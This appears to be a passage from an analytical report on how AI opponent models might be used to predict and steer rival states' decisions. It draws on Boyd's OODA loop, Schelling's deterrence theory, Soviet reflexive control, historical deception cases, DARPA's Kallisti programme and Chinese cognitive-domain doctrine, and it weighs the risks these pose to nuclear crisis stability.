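# Using AI to predict and steer an opponent's decisions, and the risk to strategic stability

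## Decision loops, deterrence and strategic stability

Governments and armed forces study how their opponents make decisions in order to predict and influence what they do next. In the past few years, the US military has begun looking for ways to use machine learning for some of this work. Some analysts expect crises between nuclear powers to become more dangerous once one side can predict and manipulate the other's choices, while others expect a state that understands its opponent better to enter fewer wars by mistake.

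In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states have warships in the same disputed strait. One state has an opponent model, a description (usually statistical) of what the other side's leader believes and wants and how he makes decisions. Its planners use the model to test a few hundred options, such as public warnings, private letters, a bomber deployment and a partial withdrawal. The model forecasts that the rival leader is most likely to recall his ships if the planners send a private letter the day after a second submarine leaves port. They follow the forecast, sending the submarine and then the letter.

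The United States has asked industry for a tool of roughly this kind. In December 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, published a notice, *Theory of Mind*, about helping officials "optimize strategies for deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries". The formal solicitation, *Kallisti*, followed in February 2025. In it, DARPA seeks software that would model what an adversary believes about the situation, what it counts as risk and reward, and which strategies it uses to get the outcomes it wants.

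### The decision loop

A decision loop is the repeated cycle in which a person or organisation observes, interprets, decides and acts. The best-known version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, developed in briefings from the 1970s to the 1990s. In the strait, the rival leader receives a report that a submarine has sailed (observe), fits it into what he already believes about the other side (orient), chooses a response (decide) and orders it (act). The response changes the situation, and the next report starts the cycle again.

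Boyd wrote down very little of his theory (Brown and Osinga, *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, 2025), and people have read him in different ways. The popular reading is that the faster side wins. In a chart included in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (Slightly East of New, 2010), Boyd did advise operating at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, getting "inside" the adversary's loop. But the reason he gave there was that rapid changes make a force look ambiguous, so the opponent can no longer form a mental picture that fits what is happening to him.

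So speed mattered to Boyd largely because of how it affected orientation, the stage to which he gave most weight. *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Johnson, 2022) sets out Boyd's fuller account, in which orientation draws on inherited traits, culture, past experience and current circumstances, and governs the other three stages, including what a person notices. Two leaders can observe the submarine equally quickly, yet one takes it for a routine patrol while the other, who remembers a surprise attack, takes it for the start of a war.

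Boyd's associate Chuck Spinney gave an artificial example, which appears in Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*. Side B runs through its decision loop faster than side A, but only A can follow how the other side is interpreting events. A then sets the pace, and B uses its extra speed to react. An AI model of an opponent, if it worked, would put its owner in A's position.

Boyd wanted to use that position destructively. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, describes his aim as shaping and disrupting the adversary's orientation. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, examines the list of effects in Boyd's 1987 briefing on command and control, which escalates from uncertainty and doubt through fear and panic to chaos. All of these effects are gains against an armoured division, but the later ones are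 hardly gains against a government with nuclear weapons, because a panicked leader still commands the weapons.

Johnson reports critics' complaints that the loop is too abstract to test and adds little outside air combat, for example in nuclear brinkmanship. Its defenders answer that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think, not as a tested model. The analogy is enough here because it shows where an outsider can intervene in someone else's decision.

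### Deterrence as influence over a choice

Deterrence is an attempt to intervene in this way. The American economist Thomas Schelling described it as persuading a potential enemy that avoiding certain actions is in its own interest. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguished this use of potential force from the application of force. A bulldozer can push through an intersection whatever anyone else wants. In an example from *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, an ordinary driver can only threaten a collision. The threat works only if the other driver sees him, values his own car and has control of it, so it has no effect on an unmanned vehicle.

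Deterrence therefore depends on what the target, the leader or government whose decision is at stake, knows and believes. The target must receive the threat in time, which may not happen if the message is delayed or stops with a junior official. It must understand which action will bring the punishment. It must also believe that the threatening state would carry out the punishment, even at some loss to itself, and that holding back will avoid it. To meet these conditions, the threatening state needs to know, in Schelling's words, "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". US planners use the term "decision calculus" for what the target expects to gain and lose by acting or by holding back.

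The last condition, assurance, is the easiest to forget. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the 1966 book, that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "and if you stop I won't". Someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) treats a credible threat and a credible assurance of restraint as joint requirements of any coercion. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (Pauly, 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma" in which steps that make a threat more severe and believable, such as sending a second submarine into the strait, tend to weaken the promise that compliance will avert it.

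The planners in the strait want the rival to undo a move he has already made. Schelling called this compellence, and it is harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and each quiet day confirms the assurance that the rival will not be punished if he holds back. A compellent threat needs a deadline and has to specify how far the rival must withdraw. He also has to trust that withdrawing will not lead to further demands.

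### Stability and the incentive to strike first

If a target comes to believe it will be attacked whatever it does, the threat raises its incentive to attack first. That possibility is the core of the theory of strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms in haste. Later writers divide strategic stability into crisis stability, which concerns the incentive to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which concerns the incentive to expand or improve an arsenal quickly for fear of falling behind.

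Equal strength does not guarantee a stable nuclear balance. Schelling compared the problem to gunfighters in the Old West. Each could kill the other, but the one who drew first would probably survive, so each had a reason to draw first. He defined a nuclear balance as stable only when neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

He put the problem into a small table. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

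| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both states like peace best, but each would rather strike first than be struck. Suppose A thinks B will attack with probability *p*. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5*p*. Attacking is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0, or 0.5 − 0.5*p*. Waiting is better as long as *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4. At *p* = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2, so A attacks even though it prefers peace.

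The threshold for attacking depends on how much a surprise attack gains. If a lone attacker gets *h* and the victim gets −*h*, waiting is better only while *p*, the estimated chance that the other side will attack, is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.9, which is still less than the value of peace, a *p* of just over 10% is enough to make attacking the better choice. An opponent model could change each side's estimate of *p*. It could also change *h*, for example by predicting how the victim would respond to a first strike.

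Schelling asked whether fear feeds on itself, with A fearing B, B fearing A's fear, and so on. He gave each side a known chance of attacking against its better judgement, through error or irrationality, and found that mutual suspicion does not multiply that chance when both players are calculating. Either the original chances are too small to matter and both sides wait, or one of the chances crosses the tipping point and both attack at once. He thought the fears would compound if the players acted from nervousness, with each becoming more likely to shoot as the other looked more likely to. It matters a good deal which case describes real governments, but this can't be determined from the table.

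By the same arithmetic, a state can be better off without the ability to attack by surprise. When A puts the chance of an attack by B at 0.6, it prefers to strike. B can work this out, so it strikes too, and both end with 0. If A could not achieve surprise, its own attack would be worth 0. Waiting would still be worth 0.1, so A would wait, and B, knowing this, would have no need to pre-empt. Schelling concluded that a state might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

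Schelling examined arms races with an example he called greatly simplified. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. When both sides have larger forces, a small lead is worth less, and neither side need panic at falling slightly behind. The example doesn't make a general case for building more weapons, but it shows that the number of weapons and the stability of the balance are separate questions. Stability depends on whether the retaliatory force would survive, which is why Schelling welcomed missile submarines that neither side could find.

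### How conflicts escalate

Nuclear war is more likely to begin through escalation than through a surprise attack in peacetime, which few people expect. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and one side may not know where the other's are.

Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly chooses to cross a line. For example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break the stalemate. It expected to gain more than it lost, but it was wrong because the United States entered the war much sooner than it had anticipated.

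Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on the other. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and advanced into North Korea. Washington considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. Beijing had tried to warn the Americans, but too subtly, and did not realise that they had failed to understand. China entered the war, which lasted more than two more years. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the line that mattered to Beijing was the 38th parallel. Historians had long assumed that China decided to intervene because UN forces were approaching the Yalu River, on the Chinese border much further north. From the Chinese side, deterrence failed because the Americans did not understand the threat.

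Accidental escalation starts with an unintended act, such as when a few German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities.

A threat may discourage deliberate escalation, but it cannot stop a state from crossing a line it does not know is there. To avoid crossing it, the state needs information about its opponent, which the opponent may be unwilling to supply because naming a threshold often means admitting a weakness. Preventing accidents requires better procedures and equipment. How often wars start by mistake is disputed. The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that history offers few examples of wars breaking out without policymakers' authorisation. This is evidence against the fear of purely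 accidental war, but it is less relevant to cases like Korea, where leaders on both sides authorised every major step and one side misread the other.

### What machine learning adds

States studied how their enemies thought long before they had computers to help. In 2013 a National Research Council report, *Analytic-Based and Non-Traditional Approaches*, described how analysts profiled adversaries to tailor deterrence to them. They questioned subject experts, gathered views from outside the United States and wrote "master narratives" of a country's mindset and beliefs. People had to revise the resulting document by hand.

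Machine learning could draw on more data than any such team could read. In Raska's sketch of a future AI-driven loop, learning systems update a profile of the adversary's behaviour as information comes in. Johnson objects that machine predictions tend to get worse where data are sparse, as with nuclear war.

Automated search is the larger change. An analyst usually takes one option and asks how the opponent would respond. Given a model of the opponent, a computer can start from the desired response and search many possible messages, deployments and concessions for those most likely to produce it. DARPA wants Kallisti to explore courses of action in simulation with "far greater breadth and efficiency than is currently possible", with human experts working alongside the algorithms. Soviet theorists had earlier worked on a similar idea called reflexive control, in which one side gives its opponent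 grounds for making the decision that side wants.

In May 2026, DARPA (2026) published a solicitation for DISCORD, a programme to speed up tactical decisions on the battlefield, not the decisions of national leaders. According to a summary by the procurement service Sweetspot, contractors are to spend 24 months building an engine that rapidly generates tactical options from live sensor data and detailed simulation. DARPA also requires that adversaries be unable to "poison, stymie, or accurately predict" the results, which implies that it expects them to build models too.

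## What it means to steer an opponent's decision

Reflexive control, the Soviet theory of steering an opponent's decisions, began as a problem in computing. In the early 1960s Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, worked at a computer centre of the Soviet Ministry of Defence, in a group that wrote algorithms for military decisions. His colleagues used game theory to look for the plan with the best guaranteed result, whatever the enemy did. In *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, Chotikul (1986) describes how Lefebvre proposed a different system in 1963. One unit would simulate his own side's decisions, another would simulate the adversary's, and a third would choose. Lefebvre developed reflexive control in response to critics who objected that a sound decision should not depend on what the adversary decides.

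Lefebvre argued that an enemy commander decides using information about the ground, his own troops and the troops facing him. Someone who can change that information can lead the commander to a decision that looks best to him but is actually best for the other side. In Lefebvre's words, this controller gives the commander "the grounds by which he is able to logically derive his own decision". The word "reflexive" refers to reflection, one mind's picture of another.

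According to Chotikul, a KGB officer wrote a classified report on the work in 1968, and the subject became secret soon afterwards. The claim of secrecy comes from Lefebvre, who emigrated to the United States in 1974 and urged Americans to take his theory more seriously, so the claim is weak evidence of how much Moscow valued the theory. V. V. Druzhinin, a colonel-general on the Soviet General Staff, discussed the theory in a 1976 book, which is better evidence.

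### Pictures of pictures

Lefebvre's notation records who believes what about whom. T is the situation. A letter added on the right names the side that holds a picture of whatever is to its left. So Tx is X's picture of the situation, Ty is Y's, and Txy is Y's picture of X's picture. The sum T + Tx + Ty + Txy describes a conflict in which both sides have a picture of the situation and Y also has a picture of X's picture.

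Suppose X's army wants to cross a river that Y's army is defending. There is a bridge in the north and a ford in the south, and Y has enough guns to cover only one of them. X plans to use the ford, so it wants Y to put its guns at the bridge.

X can start with Ty by planting a false survey that shows the ford as too deep for tanks. If Y believes it, Y concludes that nobody can cross there and sends the guns north. Chotikul lists this as the simplest kind of transfer, Tyx → Ty, in which the picture X has worked out for Y becomes Y's own picture.

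Now suppose Y has measured the ford and knows that tanks can cross. The survey is useless, but X can still influence Txy by letting Y intercept a report in which X's engineers call the ford impassable.

| Term | Whose picture | What it contains after the interception |
|---|---|---|
| T | The situation itself | Tanks can cross the ford |
| Tx | X's | Tanks can cross the ford |
| Ty | Y's | Tanks can cross the ford |
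| Txy | Y's picture of X's picture | X thinks tanks cannot cross the ford |

Y reasons that X will not try a crossing X believes is impossible, so Y moves the guns to the bridge. Y is mistaken about X, so measuring the river again would not help.

Whether the trick works depends on how far Y reasons about X's thinking. A defender who ignored X's beliefs and just guarded the easier crossing might leave the guns at the ford. *Russia’s Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) explains a scale for this kind of reasoning used by Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military theorist of the 1990s. A side that ignores its opponent has a degree of reflex of zero. A side that models its opponent, but assumes the opponent takes no account of it, has a degree of one. A side that models a degree-one opponent has a degree of two, and so on. In this theory, the side with the higher degree is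 more likely to win. But the river example suggests that X gains nothing by thinking several steps ahead if it misjudges how far Y has reasoned.

Nobody seems to have had a good way to measure that. Lefebvre told Chotikul that American society as a whole stood at zero and Soviet society at one and rising. To support this, Chotikul cites, among other things, Lefebvre's remark that guessing games were as popular with Soviet schoolchildren as jump rope was with American ones.

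Lefebvre's critics also had a point about guarantees. F. Chausov, a Russian naval captain, later measured the risk of reflexive control as the gap between what a plan achieves if the enemy behaves as forecast and what it achieves at worst. Suppose X sends all 100 of its tanks to the ford. If the guns are at the bridge, 90 get across, and if the guns are at the ford, 10 do, so the gap is 80. Splitting the force would get 40 across in either case. If *p* is the chance that Y puts the guns at the bridge, the ford plan gets an average of 10 + 80*p* tanks across, which is better than 40 only when *p* is above 0.375. X therefore needs a decent estimate of *p*, which requires a model of Y.

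### What a controller can pass to the target

The most obvious thing to pass to an opponent is a picture of the situation. Thomas gives the example of mock intercontinental missiles that the Soviet Union paraded during the Cold War. Soviet officials knew that foreign attachés at the parades would report what they saw. They also planted supporting evidence for Western intelligence services to find. They wanted the West to overrate Soviet missiles and Western scientists to waste time copying technology that did not exist.

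A controller can also give the target a goal. If X threatens a town that Y must hold, Y will aim to defend it, and X need not lie. The controller can also shape how the target reasons, which Lefebvre called its doctrine. An army that holds exercises near a border every autumn teaches its neighbour to assume that autumn troop movements are an exercise, and it can exploit that assumption once to hide preparations for an attack.

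Finally, the controller can set a deadline. In October 1993, opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. According to Thomas, who heard the story from an Interior Ministry lieutenant, police let protesters overrun one of their communication posts, and the authorities then broadcast a staged conversation between two senior officers about storming the building. One officer kept telling the other to "get the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out on the balcony and told the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to act against them. Even if the account is accurate, the two men may have had other reasons for speaking when they did.

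Russian officers turned these ideas into checklists. Major General M. D. Ionov began writing on the subject in the 1970s, when no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term, so he wrote of "control of the enemy" instead. In an article of 1995 he grouped the methods under four headings:

- Power pressure covers shows of force, ultimatums, weapons tests and higher alert levels. It also covers threats that play on the fear of irrational conduct, such as handing authority to an irresponsible person.
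- False information about the situation includes looking weak in a strong place, building mock installations in a weak one and "losing" documents on purpose.
- Influence on the enemy's decision-making algorithm includes publishing a distorted doctrine and staging war games that seem to follow routine plans. Ionov also put strikes on command posts and key figures here.
- Changes to the time available for a decision include attacking without warning, and supplying the history of a similar conflict so that the enemy jumps to a conclusion.

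Colonel S. A. Komov published a longer list in 1997 under the name "intellectual" methods of information warfare.

| Komov's method | What the enemy is meant to see or do |
|---|---|
| Distraction | See a real or imaginary threat to a vital place, such as a flank, while preparing for battle |
| Overload | Receive too many messages, many of them conflicting |
| Paralysis | See a specific threat to a vital interest or weak spot |
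| Exhaustion | Spend resources on useless operations |
| Deception | Move forces to a region that seems threatened |
| Division | Believe it must act against its coalition's interests |
| Pacification | Take preparations for an attack for routine training |
| Deterrence | See superiority that looks insurmountable |
| Provocation | Take an action that helps the other side |
| Suggestion | Receive material that affects it legally, morally or ideologically |
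| Pressure | Face material that discredits the government before its own people |

These lists show a commander what he might send, but not which item would influence a particular opponent. Leonenko wrote that to work this out, the commander has to study the enemy's "filter", the set of concepts, knowledge and experience the enemy uses to sort true reports from false ones, and then find its weak link. Ionov warned that the enemy might notice the attempt and start controlling the commander in return. He also thought a coalition would be a much harder target than a single state.

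### A definition of steering

Steering means arranging what a target sees or gains so that it chooses, by its own reasoning, what the steerer wants. The steerer must have a particular choice in mind and must pick these inputs because it expects them to lead this target to that choice. A failed attempt still counts as an attempt at steering.

Steering overlaps only partly with reflexive control. Leonenko said the goal of reflexive control was a decision unfavourable to the enemy, whereas a steerer may want one that suits both sides. The planners in the strait, for example, want the rival leader to recall his ships, and he may be better off if he does. The Soviet theory also covered more than steering. It had a "destructive" branch, which Chotikul describes as paralysing or neutralising the enemy's decision procedures.

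An attack that slows or blinds a command system reduces the target's ability to make any decision. The attacker is content if the target decides late, decides badly or doesn't decide. Komov's "overload" is usually an attack of this kind.

Coercion by threat, as with Schelling's drivers, works only if the target knows what the other side wants. A steerer may also use threats, but he does not have to reveal the choice he wants the target to make. In the river example, Y never learns what that choice is.

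In open persuasion, speakers state their purpose and give reasons they accept themselves, which the listener can examine and answer. Someone trying to steer the listener chooses reasons for their predicted effect and would use different ones if the prediction changed. Most diplomacy mixes the two, so the difference is one of degree.

Deception is steering only when the deceiver wants it to lead to a particular decision. A navy is steering when it plants a false sighting to draw enemy destroyers away from a convoy route. It is not steering when it merely hides a submarine, because it doesn't care which wrong place the enemy searches.

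### Hard cases

Operation Fortitude, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of June 1944, fits the definition. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England, named the famous General George Patton as its commander, and supported the story with dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents. They wanted Germany to keep its Fifteenth Army near Calais, even after the landings. On 9 June Juan Pujol García, a double agent the British called Garbo, told his German handlers that Normandy was a diversion. Germany kept strong forces around Calais for weeks.

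It is harder to say how much of this Fortitude achieved, because many German commanders already expected the main attack at Calais, the shortest way across the Channel. The deception had to maintain a belief, which is easier than creating one. The Allies could also read some German signals to check whether the Germans believed the story. Chotikul reports that Soviet experiments showed reflexive control working without such feedback. But without it, a planner can't tell whether the deception changed the target's decision.

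An honest threat tailored to one leader is a less obvious case of steering. Suppose the planners in the strait really will fire on the next ship that crosses a line. Their model predicts that the rival leader will back down in private but resist if humiliated, so they warn him by letter and say nothing in public. The letter is truthful and states the demand clearly. This is coercion, but it is also steering, because the planners chose the form of the threat based on a forecast of how this particular leader would react. If they had broadcast the same warning to every ship in range, it would only be coercion.

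Jamming normally falls outside the definition. In the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*, de Kievit adds a twelfth mechanism, "disruption", to Komov's eleven, drawing on Leonenko's remark that armies now have to act against machines as well as people. He includes the cyberattack that cut Ukrainian military communications over the Viasat satellite network in February 2022, and malware that made Ukrainian government computers unusable. Both did harm, but neither gave Ukrainian commanders grounds for any particular decision. He also includes the decoys that Russia flew over Ukraine in the same days. The decoys were steering, because Russia wanted air-defence crews to fire at them, and crews that fired exposed their positions to Russian aircraft. Jamming could become steering if it closed every channel except the one the steerer wanted the target to rely on.

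A leak can steer a decision even when every word of it is true. Suppose a government has authentic proof that a minister in another country took bribes, and releases it the night before that country's parliament votes on a military base because it predicts that the scandal will make the vote fail. Russian theorists allow for this. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) quotes V. N. Karankevich, who wrote in 2006 of feeding a decision-maker false information or, under certain conditions, partly true information. Yet a journalist who published the same document on the same night because the story was ready would not be steering anyone. An outsider sees the same leak in both cases and needs evidence of the sender's purpose to tell them apart, which governments seldom provide.

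### Crimea and the invasion of 2022

That lack of evidence affects most claims about reflexive control in practice. In February and March 2014, soldiers without insignia took over Crimea while Moscow denied that they were Russian, and Western governments did not intervene. De Kievit notes that several articles, some of them by Dutch officers, credit reflexive control with part of the success. *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine*, an analysis from the Institute for the Study of War, gives it a smaller role. It argues that Moscow aimed to persuade Western leaders to stay out of the conflict in Ukraine, which most of them already wanted to do, and that the same techniques would have failed against leaders determined to stop Russia.

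If so, Crimea resembles Fortitude, since in both cases the target already leaned towards the choice the other side wanted. Western inaction would then be poor evidence of control, because governments that did not want to fight over Crimea would probably have stayed out whatever Moscow told them.

The invasion of February 2022 is more informative because so much of it went wrong. De Kievit argues that Russia built reflexive control into the campaign from early 2021, and sorts its actions by Komov's categories. Several were meant to stop Ukrainians from resisting. Russian state media portrayed President Volodymyr Zelensky as a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet. In July 2021 President Vladimir Putin published an essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians. In January 2022 hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites with a warning to "be afraid", as about 190,000 Russian troops gathered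 near the borders. After the invasion began, Putin appealed by video and Russian generals contacted their Ukrainian counterparts to try to get Ukraine's army to overthrow the government or at least not fight.

The response was nearly the opposite. Civilians dug trenches and tracked Russian columns, even in the largely Russian-speaking south, and the army turned volunteers away because it had too few weapons.

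Other measures seem to have worked better. Russia explained its troop build-ups in 2021 as exercises. It also sent loaded landing ships from the Baltic through the English Channel to the Black Sea, in full view of NATO, although it could have moved the troops overland and put them on ships in Crimea. De Kievit thinks Moscow expected NATO to tell Ukraine about the ships and so draw its attention to the south-east. When the invasion started, Ukraine's best units were near the Donbas, and Russian troops outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv by twelve to one.

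The feints pointed to a region where Ukraine had already been fighting for eight years, so they fit what its commanders already expected. For the same reason, the commanders might have kept their best units there without any feints. The appeals to soldiers and civilians asked people to welcome an invader, and rested on a mistaken idea of what they wanted. Moscow seems to have believed its own forecast. De Kievit's evidence includes a bloodstained vest found in Bucha, near Kyiv, which belonged to a member of OMON, a Russian riot-police force. Riot police are useful for controlling a city that has already surrendered, so their presence suggests that Moscow expected little resistance. Russia had counted on the favourable outcome and was badly prepared for resistance, which is the risk that Chausov had tried to measure.

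### Nuclear threats and Western aid

Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine are meant to influence a different set of decisions, those of the governments that arm Kyiv. On 27 February 2022 Putin ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto special alert. That September he said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that this was not a bluff. In November 2024, within days of reports that Washington had allowed Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia, he approved a doctrine that widened the conditions for nuclear use.

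In *When Russia Deceived Itself*, Wadenstrom interprets Russia's repeated warnings about "red lines" as reflexive control. The Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press blames Western fear of "threats that never came" for the failure of Ukraine's plan for victory, and has reported that experts believe a Russian campaign delayed deliveries of American Tomahawk missiles. Russian theorists treat nuclear deterrence as part of reflexive control theory. Two of them, S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, described deterrence in 2012 as "a reflexive game" played with visions of victory, defeat and unacceptable damage.

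Western governments hesitated before sending Ukraine tanks, longer-range missiles and F-16 fighters between 2023 and 2024. But shortages, training and domestic politics also caused delays, and any government would worry about nuclear war with Russia, even without a message designed for its leader. Moscow made its threats openly and everyone knew what it wanted, so ordinary coercion explains much of the hesitation. To show steering as well, an analyst would need signs that Moscow fitted particular threats to particular leaders. Western governments did hold back from some of the steps Moscow warned against, and a deterrent threat does not have to be carried out if it works, so the fact that Russia never carried out its threats does not show that they were empty.

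### Is it control or only a label?

Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, argues that much of the Western literature has turned a narrow mathematical model into a legend. He places the real Russian debate in game theory and control systems, where some Russians consider the model too abstract to use and its estimates of an enemy's intentions too subjective. He says that applying it to whole societies would mean working with systems in which tiny initial differences produce very different results. He also cites Konyshev and Parfenov, who reject the claims about Crimea. The essay is polemical and describes the 2014 change of government in Kyiv as a coup.

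Its best evidence comes from researchers who take Russian influence seriously. Saíz Lasheras quotes *Russian reflexive control*, a 2018 study by Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer for Canada's defence research agency. They found that many activities that look like reflexive control are not, and that outsiders easily overestimate its success. They thought it was fragile and fairly easy to counter once the target knows about it, and they saw little use for it in the Canadian forces.

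Analysts can indeed apply the label to events afterwards. Thomas's 2019 paper links Ukraine's truce talks with Russia to the writings of V. L. Makhnin, a Russian theorist who described strangling an enemy in a "friendly" embrace. Thomas presents Makhnin's article as being about the conflict in Ukraine, but it appeared in the first 2013 issue of *Military Thought*, months before the protests in Kyiv began. De Kievit's method has a similar weakness. He mostly shows that an action fits one of twelve mechanisms, and categories such as "pressure" and "suggestion" are so broad that most hostile acts would fit at least one.

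Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela noticed that Russian writers on hybrid war do not mention reflexive control, and suggested that this silence might mean the debate is itself a form of deception. Saíz Lasheras answers by citing the American historian Raymond Garthoff, who remarked that the Soviets could not risk misleading their own officers just to mislead foreigners.

Russian officers study reflexive control and probably try to use it, so the sceptics are less convincing if they mean that officers have dropped the idea. Thomas found the phrase in a dictionary of military terms that *Military Thought* published in 2018, and in naval and army journals throughout the 2010s, although Kamphuis (2018) reports Giles's view that it is no longer current in Russian sources and that "perception management" has partly replaced it. It remains unproven that reflexive control has produced a major decision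 that the target would not have made anyway.

### What Russian writers expect from computers

Several Russian authors think reflexive control lacks prediction. In *Algebra informatsionnogo protivoborstva* ("The Algebra of Information Confrontation"), Rastorguev writes that the most important task in the field is to build predictive models that make reflexive control possible. In *Prikladnye modeli informatsionnogo upravleniya* ("Applied Models of Information Control"), Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2004) used game theory to develop the kind of problem Lefebvre studied. The agents in their models choose according to what they believe about the situation, what they believe others believe, and so on. The book's applications include marketing and politics.

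In 2015 the military writers V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kirishin proposed a dedicated unit for the same purpose. It would study how an opponent makes decisions and recommend "information packets" to send him. Chausov returned to the subject in 2017. He wanted commanders to reproduce the enemy's probable goals, logic and sources of information, and to use calculation and modelling to foresee how a situation would develop. He claimed that information technology now makes it possible to prevent a situation unfavourable to Russia from forming. That is a very large claim, and the experience of 2022 counts against it. His description resembles the opponent model that DARPA wants from Kallisti, but he writes about modelling and information technology in general, not machine learning. He also still treats reflexive control as the highest expression of a commander's own talent.

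Leonenko had been more cautious in 1995, because he recognized that the enemy would have computers too. A fast machine could compare reports and expose a trick that a tired staff would miss. But he also thought a computer lacks human intuition, so it might accept a false report that would make an experienced officer uneasy.

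## What Chinese, American and NATO doctrine says

Military planners in China, the United States and NATO also want to influence how an opponent decides, and they expect more help from AI than the Russian theorists of reflexive control did. Most of what they have published describes capabilities they would like to have, and much less of it describes methods already in use.

The difference is hardest to see in China, where outsiders rely on theorists' articles, textbooks and procurement notices. An article may express only one officer's opinion. A textbook is closer to official doctrine because the armed forces teach from it. A procurement notice shows that some unit was willing to buy a system, but not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked.

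### Intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, believes that AI is changing the character of war. It says "informationized" warfare, in which networks and data link the forces, is giving way to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI interprets the data and helps commanders decide. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces the idea to decades of work on command systems, starting with a pilot project in the missile force in 1973. In the 1990s, Chinese officers studied how networked American and NATO forces fought in the Gulf War and over Kosovo. They saw that networks made a force stronger but also gave its enemy something to attack.

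In May 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Chinese leaders at first believed the attack was deliberate, and some in the PLA still do. In response, China sped up work on weapons that would offset American strengths.

The PLA wants AI largely to help with its own decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the PLA is experimenting with AI to speed up and improve its decision loop. The PLA also hopes that AI advice will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps.

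The PLA's plans for the enemy's decision loop are cruder. According to Kania, its leading theorists expect to strike the other side's command, communications and sensor systems early and paralyse them, which would disrupt the enemy's decisions rather than steer them. Kania also reports that the PLA aspires to "design" future wars, but a 2016 newspaper commentary she cites for the phrase is about designing armaments, not controlling an enemy's choices.

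### Cognitive domain operations

The PLA has a separate concept, cognitive domain operations, for efforts to affect how opponents perceive, think and decide. According to Probasco and colleagues, Chinese theorists describe the aims as shaping narratives, wearing down public morale, manipulating social cohesion and influencing elites' decisions, in peacetime as well as war. The theorists build on the older "Three Warfares" doctrine, which covers psychological warfare, public opinion and legal argument.

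China already conducts some of these operations against Taiwan. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* quotes the US Defense Department's description of two Chinese military exercises around the island in May and October 2024. During both, China used official accounts and accounts impersonating Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's strength and spread false stories that the United States and Japan would not help defend Taiwan. Probasco and colleagues add that Beijing published the names and identification numbers of nearly 20 Taiwanese officers whom it accused of spreading "separatist" propaganda.

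The campaign around the exercises targeted the public, and China could run it without a model of any particular leader. China only had to assume that frightened people who feel abandoned will generally be less willing to fight. Publishing the officers' details targeted individuals, but that kind of intimidation also requires little forecasting.

### The Chinese textbook on deterrence

Chinese writing on deterrence deals with leaders more directly. The main text is *Science of Military Strategy*, a core textbook for senior officers according to China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. In *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8*, on deterrence, the PLA National Defense University writes that strategic deterrence targets the opponent's psychology, cognition and decision-making system. It works by making him conclude that an action would bring losses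 that he could not bear or that would outweigh any gain he could hope for.

The university names three requirements: strength, the determination to use it, and the communication of both to the opponent. The communication must be prompt and accurate so that he understands it correctly. Schelling would have agreed with most of this, but he would have noticed that the requirements don't include assuring the opponent that he will be safe if he holds back.

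He might also have objected to the phrase "cognitive confusion" in the same passage. The university writes that deterrence takes effect when the message produces this confusion along with psychological fear. Fear fits the theory, but a confused leader may misjudge which action will bring the punishment. The passage doesn't explain how the opponent can be confused and still understand the message correctly.

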